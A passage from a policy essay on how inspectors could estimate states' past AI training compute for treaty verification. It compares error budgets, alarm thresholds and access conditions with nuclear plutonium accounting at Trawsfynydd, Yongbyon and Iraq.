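|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip wear | 14 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 19% |
| Electricity records | 9 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 52% |
| Satellite images | 10 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 29% |
| Combined, with independent errors only | 10 | 0.22 | 1.24 | |
| Combined, with a shared error of 0.3 added | 10 | 0.37 | 1.45 | |

The inspector gives each estimate a weight proportional to one divided by its squared error, so that more precise estimates count for more. If the errors are independent, the combined error σ follows from

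1/σ² = 1/0.5² + 1/0.3² + 1/0.4² = 21.4

which gives σ = 0.22. The combination is better than any of the three estimates, because an error in one is unlikely to match the errors in the others.

But all three estimates measure running time or energy, and to turn either into FLOP the inspector has to assume how efficiently the chips worked. If the chips achieved 54% utilisation and the inspector assumed 40%, all three estimates would be too low by about the same factor of 1.35. A shared error of this size adds to the combined error as follows:

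√(0.22² + 0.3²) = 0.37

The true total is then typically within a factor of 1.45 of the estimate, or between 6.9 and 14.5 reference runs. At the upper end, more than four runs could have gone undeclared, and there is about a one-in-six chance that the true total is higher still. A 95% range would be about 5 to 21 runs.

Collecting more evidence of the same kind would reduce the error only slightly. If the inspector had four independent estimates of each type instead of one, the total error would fall from 0.37 to 0.32, and even with an unlimited number it would still be 0.3. Halving the shared error to 0.15 would reduce the total to 0.26, even with only one estimate of each type. An inspector would therefore gain more from one trustworthy record of the chips' utilisation than from any number of additional satellite images.

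The three estimates can agree closely and still share a large error, because they all depend on the same assumption about utilisation. To check for this error, the inspector needs evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption, such as the developer's own count of training tokens, or a surviving model whose size and training data are both documented.

### How much hidden material or compute would matter?

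The IAEA judges the importance of missing material by comparing it with a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

At Trawsfynydd, the 2% standard error of 73 kilograms is about nine significant quantities. An inspector whose estimate matched the declaration exactly could say with 95% confidence only that the true total was no more than about 120 kilograms higher, enough for 15 bombs. At Yongbyon, the same percentage would be about 1.5 kilograms, less than a fifth of a significant quantity. So the same method could rule out one hidden bomb in a small programme but miss a small arsenal in a large one.

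Nine or fifteen bombs matter little to a rival with thousands of its own, but they would matter a great deal if both sides had agreed to keep none. Wood and colleagues illustrated this by projecting Russia's plutonium stock through a hypothetical programme that eliminated all nuclear weapons by 2050. The uncertainty about past production remains as the stock shrinks, so on the information available in 2014, Russia's stock could reach zero at any time within a period of more than a decade. If inspectors measured every production reactor, that period would shrink to about three years.

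They also set out a formula for deciding what to measure. The material available for weapons is the amount produced, minus the amounts used in tests, lost in waste and put to other uses. An error in any of these quantities adds to the error in the result, so measuring waste to the nearest gram helps little while production is uncertain by tonnes. If two errors share a cause, the formula needs another term, as with the shared error in the compute example.

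No agency has defined a significant quantity for compute. A treaty might reasonably use the smallest training run it prohibits. The accuracy an inspector needed would then depend on how many runs the owner had declared. The table shows the largest log error that would let the inspector rule out one additional run with 95% confidence, assuming the best estimate matched the declaration.

| Reference runs declared | Largest acceptable log error |
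|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 60 | 0.01 |

A combined error of 0.37 would therefore be good enough to check an owner who declared a single run, but not one who declared two. For ten runs, the inspector would have to know the total to within about 6%. For sixty runs, roughly what China's estimated stock of chips could do in a year, the error would have to be within 1%, which is smaller than the standard error of the graphite method at a well-documented reactor.

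An inspector should worry most about recent hidden compute, because training keeps getting more efficient. This also lets smaller clusters do work that a treaty prohibits, so the treaty may have to lower its limit over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the limit below which an inspection method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and concludes that as limits fall, finding hidden sites becomes impractical before either tracking new chips or monitoring declared sites does.

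### Would a rough estimate deter cheating?

An estimate too imprecise to rule out four hidden runs might still deter a state from hiding forty. Suppose the inspector raises an alarm only if the combined estimate is above about 18 runs. With a log error of 0.37, a state that carried out ten runs and declared them all would trigger a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of an alarm would rise sharply with the number of runs a state left undeclared.

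| Runs actually completed | Runs declared | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 11 | 10 | 8% |
| 15 | 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 10 | 59% |
| 30 | 10 | 91% |

A state that hid one run would be hardly more likely to set off the alarm than an honest state, but the inspector would very probably catch one that hid twenty, if it had used chips the inspector could examine.

The strongest argument for rough estimates is that they can expose a false history without an accurate total, because a false history has to agree with every source an inspector might check. Inspectors needed only a few wipes to contradict North Korea's declaration. Someone falsifying the history of a data centre would have to make its electricity bills, chip purchases, maintenance records, network traffic and staff recollections consistent with each other. They would also have to guess which of these a future inspector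 could check, and how well. *Reconstructing nuclear histories with archives* (Göttsche, 2024) recommends that inspectors check whether a state's documents are consistent with each other before taking physical measurements.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, makes a similar argument in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which considers a secret training run spread over tens of thousands of small sites. The organisers would need to keep enough chips out of the initial count, send technicians to every site without any of them reporting it, and avoid surprise inspections. This argument may apply less well to past training, because it assumes the run violates a treaty already in force. People who worked on an ordinary training run three years ago were not bound by such a treaty,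 and might not know that part of the run was missing from a declaration.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each of four independent checks had a 30% chance of exposing an omission, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 76%. But if the state controlled the records behind three of them and could falsify all three together, they would work more like a single check, and the chance would fall to 51%. As with the compute estimate, the inspector needs evidence from different sources, preferably including some the state doesn't control.

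One objection to measuring total compute is that a state could still lie about what it had done with the compute, even if an inspector confirmed the total perfectly. This seems right, and it means that rough totals can only show that a small owner could not have carried out a prohibited run, or expose very large omissions.

Another objection is that an ambiguous discrepancy can be worse than none. The inspector's test would raise an alarm for 59% of declarations that conceal half of the true total and for 5% of honest ones. If one declaration in ten concealed that much and the rest were honest, about 43% of all alarms would concern honest states. If only one in fifty did, about 80% would, and a government that treated every alarm as proof would accuse more honest states than dishonest ones.

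Iraq shows how serious the consequences can be. UNSCOM's discovery of the missing growth media exposed a lie in 1995, but other gaps in Iraq's accounts persisted for years. In 2003, the United States cited unaccounted-for biological agents in making its case for war. Investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. Iraq apparently could not prove that it had destroyed material for which it had kept no reliable records, and a company might similarly struggle to prove that its chips had sat idle or that its training runs had failed.

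An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and foreign policy, considers a US–China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. According to the analysis, attempts to solve one verification problem can worsen another. More intrusive inspections may reveal strategically valuable information, but limiting them leaves uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive inspections. Estimates of past compute would probably add to this problem, because they start with more uncertainty than a monitoring system would.

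These objections are a good reason not to treat a rough estimate as proof of a violation. They are a weaker argument against making estimates at all, because governments will estimate their rivals' compute use anyway, probably in secret and with less evidence. It would be safer to agree beforehand how large a discrepancy must be before it leads to questions, and what additional access the state under examination must then provide.

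### How the conclusions depend on access

An inspector could reduce the shared error most with full access. The owner's logs would show the chips' clock speeds and utilisation, and re-running parts of the declared work would help to check the logs. If this reduced the shared error in the example from 0.3 to 0.1, the total error would be 0.24. That is just small enough to exclude a third run by an owner who had declared two, but about four times too large to exclude an eleventh run by an owner who had declared ten. For plutonium, full access means taking graphite samples, checking the reactor's dimensions and interviewing the operators, which could reduce the error to 2–3%.

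Full access to declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting an IAEA practice in which inspectors compare a building with its design documents, partly to check for hidden rooms. They also propose asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment where they have delivered it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China cooperate closely to locate each other's chips. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000. If each matched an H100's performance, they could complete seven or eight reference runs a year at 40% utilisation.

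When access is limited, the reliability of an inspection depends heavily on who chooses what the inspector sees. If a tenth of an owner's server racks had a false history, an inspector who examined 30 racks at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one with a false history. If the owner chose the 30, that chance could be zero. Without utilisation logs, examining more racks would also not reduce the shared error, which would stay at around 0.3.

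The timing of access can matter as much. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) points out that conventional methods measure plutonium only at particular moments, often long after a reactor has made it. If a state expels inspectors before such a moment, as North Korea in effect did, they learn nothing about that period. The paper proposes continuously monitoring antineutrinos, which are particles that a running reactor emits. It estimates that this would measure the plutonium in a core to within about 15%, far less precisely than the graphite method, but inspectors would have all the data up to the day they had to leave. For AI, a fairly imprecise meter installed now could likewise prove more useful than a much more precise inspection that a government refuses in five years.

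Remote observation works best for a small programme at a known site. Outsiders' estimate of Yongbyon's plutonium is uncertain by only 9.9 kilograms, or a little over one significant quantity, because North Korea has made nearly all its plutonium in one reactor that satellites have watched for decades. Large AI programmes have no comparable site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is or what it has been used for.

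Scher and Thiergart judge that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They cite an estimate of only about 500 data centres above that size worldwide, few enough to examine one by one, but warn that a state might power a hidden site with a naval reactor, so that a search of the electricity grid would not find it. They also note that the amount of computing that chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster as fast as the one in the reference run would need about 34 megawatts instead of 140 after three years, and its owner could divide it between four sites of about 8.5 megawatts each, which satellites might miss.
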